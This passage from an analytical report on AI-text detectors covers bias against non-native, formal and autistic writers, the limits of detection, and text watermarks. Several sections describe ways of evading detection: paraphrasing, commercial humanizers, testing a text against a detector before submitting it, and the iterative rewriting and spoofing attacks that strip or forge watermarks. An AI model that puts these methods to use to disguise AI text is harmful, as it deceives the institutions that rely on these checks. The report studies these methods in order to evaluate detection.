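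The absolute rates are much less reliable than the changes. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as AI. For the detector that uses average log-likelihood, this puts the cutoff at a perplexity of about 148, while the documents' average score corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 20. Almost any competent English prose would fall below that cutoff and be flagged as AI, so the rate of nearly 100% is little evidence about non-native writers. Their formula for Binoculars treats a high ratio as a sign of AI, but the original detector treats a low ratio as the sign. Unless the researchers inverted the ratio first, the 0.0% they report for Binoculars isn't its real false positive rate.

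The test included none of the main commercial detectors. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, which has an interest in how detectors treat edited documents. The results don't obviously help the company, since editing made several detectors more likely to flag a document.

### Correct grammar and formal prose

Editing can raise or lower a text's perplexity. A richer vocabulary makes the text less predictable, as in the TOEFL experiment, while correcting mistakes makes it more predictable, because language models usually give grammatical errors a low probability. Smirnov found that minimal grammar correction alone raised the AI score of non-native essays by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times its effect on writing by fluent native speakers. This would explain why the Oxford colleague whom Webb-Davies describes got higher scores as their English improved.

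An honest student can't know whether correcting an essay will make a flag more or less likely. Help from a university's writing centre may raise the student's mark and, with some detectors, the essay's AI score. *Who Writes What* (2025), which tested mostly open-source detectors on texts by Asian learners of English, suggests that greater proficiency can raise the risk of a flag as well as lower it, because polished second-language prose can resemble a model's.

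Smirnov argues that the writers most at risk are native speakers who write formally. At its default threshold, a classifier that Smirnov trained flagged 70% of formal student essays by native speakers and 33.5% of articles from the *New York Times*. For two of the three types of classifier, adjustments reduced the false positive rate on non-native exam essays to 13% or less but did not protect the formal native essays. The same mechanism could produce both this result and the TOEFL result, although they seem to contradict each other. The exam essays may have contained enough mistakes to look unpredictable, while the TOEFL essays were plain and correct enough to look predictable.

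The share of formal essays that the classifier flagged depended heavily on the threshold. It was 5.5% at a threshold that caught 90% of AI text from familiar sources, but 40% at one that allowed only 1% false alarms on the different collection of human writing where Smirnov had measured it. A university that adopts a vendor's "1%" setting likewise assumes that its students write like the people in the vendor's test.

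### Autistic writers and students with disabilities

Several autistic people have said that detectors or teachers mistook their writing for AI. One student thought her "formulaic" style was to blame. Chambers and Kelley looked for a wider pattern by running about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2. One group of posts came from 13 forums for autistic people, and the other came from 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice.

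The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the other posts. Posts in the autism forums were shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test on about 33,000 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five flags per thousand posts. After adjustment for other features of the text, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for posts from the autism forums.

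Perplexity doesn't explain the difference, because it was about the same in both groups or slightly higher in the autism forums. Chambers and Kelley suggest that autistic writing may combine repeated phrases with unusual ones, but they did not test this.

The researchers also think the true difference may be larger, because some autistic people post in general forums and some people without autism post in the autism forums, which makes the groups more alike. That would be right if autism were the only difference between the forums, but the researchers did not match the posts by topic, and some posts date from after 2020, when people could have used AI to write them. Either factor could have widened or narrowed the gap.

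A comparison with Park and colleagues' results suggests that the kind of text matters far more here than the kind of writer. They used a version of the same OpenAI detector, listed as RoBERTa in the table, and it flagged 93.1% of their unedited documents but under 2% of the Reddit posts. Either the detector reacts very strongly to formal English or the two teams set it up differently. Either way, the Reddit rates can't be applied to university essays or to current commercial detectors.

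There is less evidence about other disabilities. Chambers and Kelley mention two neurodivergent writers who tested their own work on several detectors and got false positive rates well above the vendors' claims, but a few texts by two people can't represent a group. GPTZero's clean result covers 1,172 essays by students with disabilities, a label that may combine conditions that affect writing in very different ways, such as dyslexia, with others that don't affect it at all. If a detector misread the style of only one small group, the combined figure could easily hide the problem.

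### Race and varieties of English

*BAID* (2025), a benchmark with more than 200,000 samples, compares four openly available detectors across race, disability, dialect and other categories. It reports recall on human-written texts instead of false positive rates. If recall here means the share of those texts correctly labelled as human, Desklib was right on 87% of essays by African American students, 85% of those by Hispanic students and 65% of those by American Indian students. The other three detectors also did best on African American students' essays and worst on American Indian students' essays, with smaller gaps.

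Results for dialect depended almost entirely on the detector. On texts in African American Vernacular English, Desklib had a recall of 20%, while another detector, ZipPy, had a recall of 98%. Yet ZipPy's recall on essays by African American students was only 21%. A student's race and the dialect of a text are separate measures, and a detector can do well on one and badly on the other. After setting the threshold to catch 90% of AI text, Smirnov found false positive rates near zero on dialect texts, including African American English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

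African American English is also a poor substitute for Nigerian or Zimbabwean English when assessing the risk to a writer such as Simbarashe Kundizeza. The closest evidence is the test that Whitcomb cites, in which Pangram flagged none of 150 older articles from the *Pan African Review*. That result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 2%, and edited journalism differs from literary fiction. Nobody appears to have published a large test of current detectors on fiction that African authors wrote before ChatGPT, although publishers and prizes could assemble one from their archives.

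### Who gets checked

Writers whose work is checked more often can face more false accusations, even when a detector's error rates are the same for every group. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 honest stories from each of two groups of writers, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of stories from each. If the editors check 400 stories from one group and 100 from the other, they can expect four false flags in the first group and one in the second. Testing the detector would not reveal this disparity, because it comes from the editors' choice of which stories to check.

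People can also come under suspicion without a detector. Chambers and Kelley describe an autistic professor who was accused of using AI to write emails. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers were twice as likely as white or Latino teenagers to report this. The survey doesn't show whether each accusation came from a detector or a teacher's suspicion, and some of the teenagers' accounts may be inaccurate. The gap could come from detectors that wrongly flag Black students more often or from teachers who doubt Black students' work more readily.

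Bender considers racism and the impossible standards of credibility demanded of Black authors a larger problem than any detector's accuracy. In her view, software lets people present their suspicion of Black authors as objective. If she is right, a more accurate detector would produce fewer false flags but wouldn't correct bias in choosing whose writing to test. It might make selective testing easier to defend, because each flag would look more convincing.

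Checking everyone would remove this bias at the first step. In the example, the magazine would expect ten false flags in each group, raising the total from five to twenty. Editors would still decide which flags to pursue. Many universities already have Turnitin's score for every submission, so any unequal suspicion there is more likely to affect which students an instructor refers. To detect this, a university would have to compare the number of flagged essays with the number of referrals in each group.

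### Whether every detector must be biased

Smirnov argues that the bias is structural for detectors that have to recognise text from unfamiliar language models. The experiments suggest that predictability is the main signal that carries over from one model to another, and formal human writing is also predictable. One classifier caught 90% of the text from unfamiliar models only by also flagging 69% of formal human writing from unfamiliar collections. Among 56 publicly deployed detectors, Smirnov found none that was both fair to formal writers and reliable on new models. None of the technical corrections in the study removed the bias without weakening detection or moving the errors to another group.

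The conclusion is limited, because the same classifier had to flag only 13% of the human writing when it came from a familiar source. The only solution Smirnov found was to train the detector on labelled examples of formal human writing, which requires collecting examples for every group that needs protection. Pangram's developers say they do something similar by adding wrongly flagged human documents and non-native English to the training data. A company that retrains its detector whenever a new language model appears also depends less on recognising text from unfamiliar models.

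Watermark detection avoids this bias. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that watermark detectors look for a pattern that is equally likely to appear by chance in any human-written text.

Bias against plain or formal prose is common among detectors that rely on how predictable the text is, and probably hard to avoid in small classifiers that nobody retrains, but not every detector has it. For long essays by American students, the best commercial products seem to have reduced it so far that the vendors can't find it in their own tests. There is too little evidence to tell whether the same is true for short answers, professionally edited manuscripts, writing by autistic adults, and African fiction.

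### What an institution would have to measure

In *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, Do (2026) calls on institutions that use a detector to publish the false positive rate they assume and compare it with their number of submissions and share of international students. An average rate isn't enough for this comparison, because the rate may differ between groups. Suppose students write 100,000 honest essays, 30,000 of them by international students, and the detector flags 0.5% overall. If the rate is the same for everyone, 150 of the 500 false flags fall on international students. If the rate for home students is only 0.1%, 430 do, and the rate for international students is 1.4%. If both groups used AI equally often, a flag would then also be less likely to be right for an international student than for a home student.

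The university would need to measure each group's false positive rate on the same assignments and under the same conditions. It would also have to define the groups carefully. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) points out that many authors at American institutions grew up elsewhere, so an institutional address is a poor guide to a person's first language. The comparison of ICLR abstracts has the same weakness because it classified authors by the country where they were based. A university could instead ask volunteers about their language history and any condition that affects their writing, and keep the answers from anyone who handles misconduct cases.

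Detecting a difference between two low rates takes a very large sample. If a detector flags 0.2% of one group's essays and 0.1% of another's, a university would need about 23,500 authenticated essays from each group to have an 80% chance of noticing. Setting a limit that no group's rate may exceed is more practical. To test a limit of 0.5%, the university would need about 600 essays from each group, none of them flagged. Finding that many by autistic students might take several years or the help of other universities. If a group is too small to test, the university would have no measured rate to rely on when a student from that group is flagged.

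## How rewriting changes what detectors catch

A low false positive rate protects honest writers, but institutions buy detectors to find people who present AI text as their own. Most published catch rates come from tests on unedited AI text. People who want to hide their AI use can have the text rewritten or ask a model for a less typical style. Others use AI only to polish their own prose, which produces a mix of human and AI writing that detectors often miss.

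### Early tests of paraphrasing

For *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues trained a model to rewrite whole paragraphs, using different English translations of the same novels as examples. They used this model to rewrite passages of about 300 tokens from three language models, rewriting each passage once. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human text.

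DetectGPT caught 70.3% of the original passages from GPT-2 but only 4.6% of the most heavily rewritten ones. OpenAI's detector caught 30.0% of passages from the newer GPT-3.5 before rewriting and 15.6% after. By an automatic measure, between 88% and 99% of the rewrites kept the original meaning better than a typical human paraphrase does.

Some of these detectors missed most of the AI-generated text even before rewriting. GPTZero caught 7.1% of the original GPT-3.5 passages. When GPT-3.5 answered questions instead of continuing Wikipedia articles, rewriting lowered the OpenAI detector's catch rate only from 40.5% to 38.1%.

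Krishna and colleagues proposed that the company running a language model store every output and search the store for passages whose content resembles a suspect text. This defence doesn't depend on style. They tested it on stores of 15 million passages, again allowing 1% false positives. The search found 97.3% of rewritten passages on material from old books and 80.4% of those on Wikipedia topics. With a store of one million, it found 98.3% and 90.0%. It worked poorly on very short texts, finding fewer than a quarter when the search used only the first 20 words.

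This defence can't cover models that people run on their own computers, and it requires a company to keep its users' conversations. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found that five rounds of rewriting reduced the defence's catch rate from 100% to below 60%. Human raters judged that about 70% of the repeatedly rewritten passages preserved the content well. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* points out that a failed search doesn't show whether the rewriting changed the meaning or the search missed a text with the same meaning.

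A store of outputs could also incriminate honest writers. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a teacher who asks a model to paraphrase a student's essay. The paraphrase enters the store, and a later search matches the student's original to it. This could also happen without malice if a student asked a chatbot to proofread an essay. The company would have to check the request as well as the output to see who wrote the text first.

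### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any detector can separate human from AI text:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 1/2 is no better than a coin toss. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if people and models produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

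At any threshold, the texts a detector flags form one such set, so its catch rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. This limits the AUROC, which is the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false positive rate. If the catch rate is always as high as TV allows, up to 100%, that area is 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. At a TV of 0.2, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 21% of AI texts.

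The pessimistic conclusion also assumes that TV shrinks as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found this pattern in an artificial language with sequences of three tokens, and in estimates for GPT-2 models of increasing size. They acknowledge that measuring TV for real text is extremely difficult. Krishna and colleagues add that the proof doesn't apply to their search, because the search uses a record of past outputs and works however human the text seems.

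Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but dispute the conclusion. If a detector has several independent samples from the same source, small differences add up, and the total variation distance (TV) between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. By their formula, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance requires about four times as many samples.

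Suppose a phrase occurs in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, and the sentences are otherwise identical. The total variation distance between AI and human text is then 0.1 for a single sentence, so a detector's AUROC can't exceed 0.595. Counting the phrase over 100 independent sentences would raise the AUROC to about 0.92, and over 400 sentences to above 0.99.

Chakraborty and colleagues are considering cases such as a social media account with many posts. A marker often has only one essay, and its sentences are not independent. If a student habitually uses a phrase the detector associates with AI, 400 sentences will only increase the detector's confidence in the same mistake.

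We can learn little about current detectors from the limit, because nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between a university's student essays and the AI text its students might submit. Measured results can provide a minimum for TV, though. If a detector catches 90% of AI texts and flags 1% of human ones, TV is at least 0.89 for those kinds of text. A poor result doesn't show that detection is impossible, since a better detector might succeed on the same texts.

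### Epoch AI's test of imitation

In 2026 Epoch AI tested whether detectors could still recognise AI text when a model imitated a particular author. The human writing consisted of 495 passages of about 500 words, five by each of 99 established authors. They came in equal numbers from blogs, fiction and scientific papers, all published before 2022.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one imitation of every author, based on that author's five passages. Each model also wrote a passage on the same topic from a plain request of a few words. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain AI passages. Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that formatting would not reveal the source, and used each detector's default verdict.

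| Texts | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero, May 2026 model | Originality Turbo 3.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plain AI passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Fiction imitations missed, of 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Blog imitations missed, of 99 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Scientific imitations missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

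All three detectors caught almost every plain AI passage, but each missed about a quarter or more of the scientific imitations. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote, and GPTZero missed 12 of the same 33. Originality's worst result was on GPT-5.5's imitations, where it missed 13 of 33. With so few passages in each group, the true miss rates could be far from these; Pangram's rate on Gemini's imitations could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Scientific imitations may have been hardest to catch because scientific conventions leave less room for a person's style to differ from a model's, but Epoch AI doesn't establish the reason.

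Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict as a miss, because a model had written every word of these passages. Counting "Mixed" as a catch would lower Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Neither detector gave that verdict to any of the 495 human passages, though both gave it to some of the old admissions essays.

The card by Masrour and colleagues for Pangram 3.3 reports a miss rate of 0.00% on 48,443 AI-generated academic texts. The card gives no separate rate for text that imitates an author, so this result is compatible with missing a quarter of the scientific imitations. A university that relied on the card alone would not learn how often the detector misses such imitations.

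Epoch AI tested only one way of avoiding detection. The writers imitated were professionals whose published work may have been in the models' training data, so the miss rates may be different for students. If imitation works as well for students, it would also weaken a check that universities recommend, comparing a suspicious essay with the student's earlier writing.

### Commercial humanizers

A humanizer is a commercial tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. Pangram (2025) audited 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools in January 2025. In Pangram's results, GPTZero caught 95.6% of AI texts before rewriting and 34.5% afterwards. Binoculars fell from 94.4% to 29.7%, and Pangram's existing model from 100% to 73.1%. Pangram then added humanized text to its training data, and the retrained model caught 93.7%.

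Despite that improvement, a later version remained vulnerable to at least one humanizer. In 2026, Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through one commercial humanizer. For the abstracts based on papers from 2023 to 2025, Pangram 3.2's miss rate rose from 13.5% to 96.6%, and GPTZero's from 38.4% to 96.1%. Running both detectors would have caught at most about 7% of these humanized abstracts.

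The researchers tested one humanizer at one setting, on texts that averaged 180 words before rewriting. They did not check whether the rewriting preserved the scientific meaning, so some humanized abstracts may have been too garbled to submit.

Newer versions of Pangram may do much better. Pangram reports that version 3.3 catches twice as many commercially humanized texts as version 3.2. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) claims that version 4 is more robust to attempts to evade detection, and The Decoder reports the company's figure that it catches 98.83% of text from 13 humanizers. These results come from the vendor's own tests, and the humanizers can change too. If version 3.3 had only doubled the catch rate on Karr and colleagues' recent abstracts, it would still have missed about 93% of them.

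Humanizers vary widely in how well they evade detectors. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) analysed a public comparison from October 2026 in which 11 tools rewrote the same 33 AI texts and seven commercial detectors scored the results. On average, the detectors put the probability of human authorship at 0.13 for the least successful tool and 0.96 for the most successful. A catch rate for "humanized text" therefore means little without a list of the tools used.

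Rewriting AI text doesn't always make it harder to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used a small language model to rewrite 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two collections. After light rewriting, every detector separated AI from human text at least as well as before, apparently because the second model added its own patterns. Heavier rewriting made detection harder but not impossible.

Humanizers can also introduce errors that a reader could find. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted passages survived rewriting. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted passages, many of which were sample phrases rather than anyone's actual words. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. Only 20 documents contained a checkable detail, so these percentages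 are rough. The tools that best evaded detectors did not reliably make more errors.

A teacher who has only the humanized essay can't compare it with the earlier AI draft, but can check its figures and quotations against the sources it cites. A wrong number would be evidence independent of the detector's score, though it would be more direct evidence of carelessness than of AI use.

### Human text that AI has edited

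According to Pangram, two-thirds of the writing requests that people send to ChatGPT ask it to modify text they supply. Detectors miss human text that a model has rewritten more often than text that a model wrote from scratch. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Binoculars and a similar detector, Fast-DetectGPT, caught 91% to 94% of directly generated text but only 15% to 31% of rewritten human text, both at a 1% false positive rate.

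Their own, harsher test used 92 passages by US federal agencies and AI rewrites of them that deliberately exaggerated the habits of AI prose. At a threshold that flagged about 5% of the human originals, Binoculars caught 5% of the rewrites, which is no better than guessing. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both had an AUROC below 0.4 on rewrites by models from 2026, meaning they tended to rate the human originals as more AI-like than the rewrites. Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to possible answers, caught 73% of all the rewrites when its threshold was set in the same way. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, however, it flagged 24% of the human originals.

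Detection appears to depend on how much of the human text a model receives. In the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram 3.2 missed under 3% of abstracts that the model wrote afresh from an article, and GPTZero missed about 15%. Both missed far more of the abstracts that the model only reworded, and Pangram missed about a third of the older ones.

A high AUROC doesn't prevent such misses. Pangram's AUROC was 0.98 when Karr and colleagues compared the older abstracts with their reworded versions. But an institution has to use a particular threshold, and these misses occurred at a threshold of 0.50.

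Pangram has trained its software to estimate how much AI has edited a text. The company used human texts that three language models had altered in response to 303 different editing requests, so it could compare each edited version with the original. Documents that combine separate human and AI passages remain difficult to classify. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* describes a test of a 2024 article that openly credited many passages to ChatGPT. Pangram 4.1 classified the whole file as 93% human, and some of the credited passages were in segments it labelled human with high confidence. The paper presents this as a result for one composite document, not as proof of a general failure.

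### Who can test a text first

A person who plans to deceive an institution can run a text through a detector before submitting it and revise it if the detector flags it. Honest writers have no reason to do this, and many learn how a detector classifies their writing only when someone accuses them.

Sadasivan and colleagues measured how much this opportunity helps. A trained classifier from OpenAI caught all the AI passages before paraphrasing and about 92% after one paraphrase. When the researchers made ten paraphrases of each passage and kept the one with the least suspicious score, the classifier caught 80%. If each paraphrase had had an independent 8% chance of escaping detection, it would have caught only about 43%. Some passages evidently remained recognisable through repeated rewriting, so testing first helped but did not guarantee escape. The experiment used GPT-2 text and an old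 detector, so the advantage may differ in size today.

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing is now more likely to be punished than deliberate evasion, because Pangram flagged most of the reworded abstracts but almost no humanized AI text. This conclusion holds for an institution that permits such rewording but punishes people whose text is flagged. It doesn't extend to writers who use no AI, since neither detector flagged any abstracts from before ChatGPT.

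Evasion can nevertheless make a flag less trustworthy for everyone. Suppose that the hypothetical university receives 10,000 AI essays and 90,000 human ones, and that its detector flags 1% of the human essays. Suppose also, using invented catch rates, that it catches 95% of undisguised AI essays and 5% of disguised ones. If nobody disguises AI text, 9,500 flags are correct and 900 are false, a predictive value of 91%. If nine in ten of the AI essays are disguised, only 1,400 flags are correct and 900 are still false, so the predictive value falls to 61%. A flagged student is now much more likely to be innocent, even though the detector's false positive rate hasn't changed.

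Melbourne withholds the detector's report from students, but they can still test their essays on another product before submitting them. A university could instead recheck stored essays when a better detector appears, since students can't test against software that doesn't exist yet. But an innocent student might then have to defend an essay years after deleting the drafts.

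## Whether watermarks would do better

Some critics of detectors would rather have AI companies watermark their models' text by leaving a pattern in the word choices as the text is generated. Readers can't see the pattern, but a program with the right key, here called a checker to distinguish it from a detector, can test for it later. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark some of their models' text, partly because European law requires it.

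### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described the best-known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), the software combines a secret key with the preceding token or tokens to produce a random-looking number. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed bonus. A large bonus makes the watermark harder to remove but degrades the prose, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains.

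The scores are logarithmic, so a bonus of 2 multiplies a green word's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "overcast" is green, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives a red word a probability of 99.9%, it will still pick that word more than 99% of the time. The watermark therefore builds up where several words are plausible and hardly appears in formulas, names or fixed phrases.

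The checker needs the text and the key, but not the model. It recreates the lists and counts how many of the words are green. If half the vocabulary is green each time, about half the words in an unmarked text should be green too. For G green words out of n, the checker calculates how many standard deviations the count is above that expectation:

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

An unmarked text of 200 words should have about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the checker counts 140, the z-score is (140 − 100)/√50 ≈ 5.7. A count that high would occur by chance in about one in 130 million unmarked texts.

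If the writer paraphrases the text and only 113 of the 200 words are green, z is about 1.8, and about one unmarked text in 26 would have at least that many green words by chance. A university that flagged every text with 113 or more would wrongly flag about 3,500 of 90,000 honestly written essays of that length.

A longer text can make up for a weaker watermark. With the same 56.5% share of green words, a text of 2,000 words has a z of about 5.8, slightly above the original's. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern in an experiment with a related scheme. Paraphrasing the text and translating it into Chinese and back both weakened the watermark, but the checker recovered a stronger signal from longer passages.

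### A false positive rate that can be calculated

A university has to measure an ordinary detector's false positive rate on human essays, but a watermark's rate can be calculated in advance, because people who don't know the key can favour green words only by luck. For a 200-word text, a threshold of 127 green words gives a false positive rate just under 0.01%.

The calculation assumes that each word is a separate coin toss, but repetition can break that assumption. If a form repeats the same 20 words ten times and 14 of the 20 happen to be green, the checker counts 140 green words out of 200 and reports a z of 5.7. Yet at least 14 of 20 words will be green by chance about once in 17 times. A checker can avoid this error by counting each combination of a word and its preceding words only once.

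The usual way to convert z into a probability relies on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for short texts. For 14 green words out of 20, it gives a probability of 3.7%, while the exact figure is 5.8%. Calculating the exact probability fixes this error, but a short text still provides little evidence. About one in a thousand ten-word sentences without a watermark would be all green by chance.

The assumption also fails when an honest writer quotes a watermarked passage, because the key influenced those words. Software may not behave as the theory predicts, either. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) measured a false positive rate of 5.4% for an openly available configuration of Google's watermark. A university would still need to test a checker on unwatermarked writing, but it could compare the results with the calculation to tell when something was wrong.

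### SynthID-Text and its test on Gemini users

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the green bonus with a tournament. The software draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. In each round, it uses the key and the few preceding words to assign every candidate a random-looking value, such as 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher value wins its pairing, with ties broken at random. The checker later recalculates these values for the words in a text and tests whether they are higher than expected by chance.

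Suppose the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a probability of one half each, and the software draws two candidates. Half the time it draws one of each. If the key favours "overcast" in this context, the software chooses "overcast" from every mixed pair, which raises the word's overall probability to three quarters. Across contexts the key favours each word equally often, so neither becomes more common on average. Nature Asia's summary of the paper distinguishes this mode, which preserves quality, from one that sacrifices a little quality for a stronger watermark.

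Google tested the method by sending some of its Gemini chatbot's traffic to a watermarked model, and collected about 20 million responses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for the unmarked model. In a separate study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that a watermark doesn't have to make the writing worse. The ratings don't show whether a checker could still recognise a Gemini essay after a student had edited it.

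### How much editing a watermark survives

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, the checker found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. OpenAI set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. A university would want a stricter threshold, which would miss more marked text.

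Replacing words with synonyms reduced detection far more, according to Fan's (2026) article in the newspaper China Science Daily, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In 400-token passages, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced, and to 17% when 25% were.

The dependence on preceding words helps explain why modest editing can have such a large effect. In a common version of SynthID-Text, each token's value depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one can disturb five values. If an editor replaces one token in ten at random, about 59% of tokens keep both themselves and their four predecessors. If the editor replaces one in four, only about 24% do. (OpenAI's watermark may use a different number of preceding tokens.)

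Two 2026 studies tested how well SynthID-Text withstands rewriting, but they report very different detection rates even for unedited text. *SAMark* reports that the detector identified nearly all the unedited watermarked texts. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, the detector identified only a fifth and classed the rest as uncertain.

| Test | Caught before editing | Caught after editing |
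|---|---|---|
| textGrain, 400 tokens, 1% false positives | 92% | 66% (10% of words replaced), 17% (25% replaced) |
| SynthID-Text in *SAMark*, 1% false positives | 99–100% | 23–59%, depending on the rewriting and the texts |
| SynthID-Text in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* | 20% | about 0.3% |

How much a SynthID checker catches evidently depends heavily on its settings and the kind of text, so an institution can infer little from the name "SynthID" alone. But rewriting removed much of the signal in both studies. In the second, paraphrasing erased the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts where the checker had found it. That paper also cites a 2025 study in which SynthID-Text's catch rate was 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

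*SAMark* proposes putting the watermark in the meaning of passages instead of in individual words. When text was rewritten more heavily, SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 23.8% to 10.4%, while the new scheme's stayed nearly constant. The researchers were testing their own scheme, but the idea is sensible because a paraphrase is supposed to change the words and keep the meaning.

Developers can retrain an ordinary detector on rewritten text, but nobody can retrain a checker to find a watermark that is no longer there.

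### The impossibility argument

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no watermark can resist every attacker who wants to keep the text's quality. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether an altered text is still as good as the original. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, when repeated enough times, can turn one good answer into almost any other.

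An attacker can remove a watermark by repeatedly changing the text and keeping only the changes that don't lower its quality. After enough steps, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the same request. A watermark with a low false positive rate can be present in only a small share of those answers, so the final text almost certainly lacks it. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

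Both assumptions are plausible for an ordinary essay, which can be worded well in very many ways and is easier to judge than to write. They are less plausible for a text that has only a few good versions, but such a text also leaves little room for a watermark. The proof doesn't show that removal is quick or takes little computation. The possibility of removal also doesn't protect a student who pastes in a chatbot's answer unchanged.

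### Imitated watermarks

An attacker may also imitate a watermark so that human writing appears to come from a model, which researchers call spoofing. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that some schemes are vulnerable to "watermark stealing", in which attackers learn enough of the pattern to remove or imitate it. The European Commission (2026) therefore includes how hard a watermark is to learn and forge among its criteria for judging marking techniques.

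The one-in-130-million figure in the worked example covers only accidental matches, not the chance that somebody with a grudge altered the document. Version history or the student's own copy could help show whether that happened.

### Why ordinary detectors are still in use

OpenAI had a working watermark that it didn't release. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reported in August 2024 that the system had been ready for about a year and that the company was divided over it. According to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, OpenAI's internal research found that nearly a third of users would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text.

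OpenAI also gave reasons unrelated to losing customers. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* reports the company's view that its watermark could survive local paraphrasing but not translation or rewording by another model. OpenAI also worried about stigmatising AI as a writing tool for people whose first language isn't English. Unlike the early detectors, a watermark wouldn't flag these writers when they had used no AI, but it would flag those who wrote an essay themselves and had a model translate it.

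OpenAI has since changed its position and plans to watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text by default for users in the European Union. Customers anywhere who build on its models can turn the watermark on. The default isn't global, so a checker will usually find no watermark in an essay that a student in Minnesota generates with ChatGPT. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide, and says it does so because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

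Models with downloadable weights leave a larger gap. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, points out that the software running Claude adds its watermark while generating text, without retraining the model. Someone running a downloaded model can therefore skip such a step. They can also use that model to rewrite watermarked text from a commercial chatbot.

Each company that watermarks text has its own key, and possibly its own method. Anthropic's checker can't recognise Gemini's watermark, so a university would have to ask every provider about every essay. If it used ten checkers, each with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, about 9.6% of honest essays would be flagged at least once. Lowering each checker's false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about 1%, but the checkers would miss more marked text. If all ten found nothing, the student might still have used an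 unmarked model or rewritten the text.

### Who holds the key

Detector companies can't look for Claude's watermark because Anthropic hasn't given them the key. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* lists "does this mean Turnitin finally works?" among the questions academics asked after the announcement. The watermark doesn't help Turnitin unless Anthropic gives it access to a checker.

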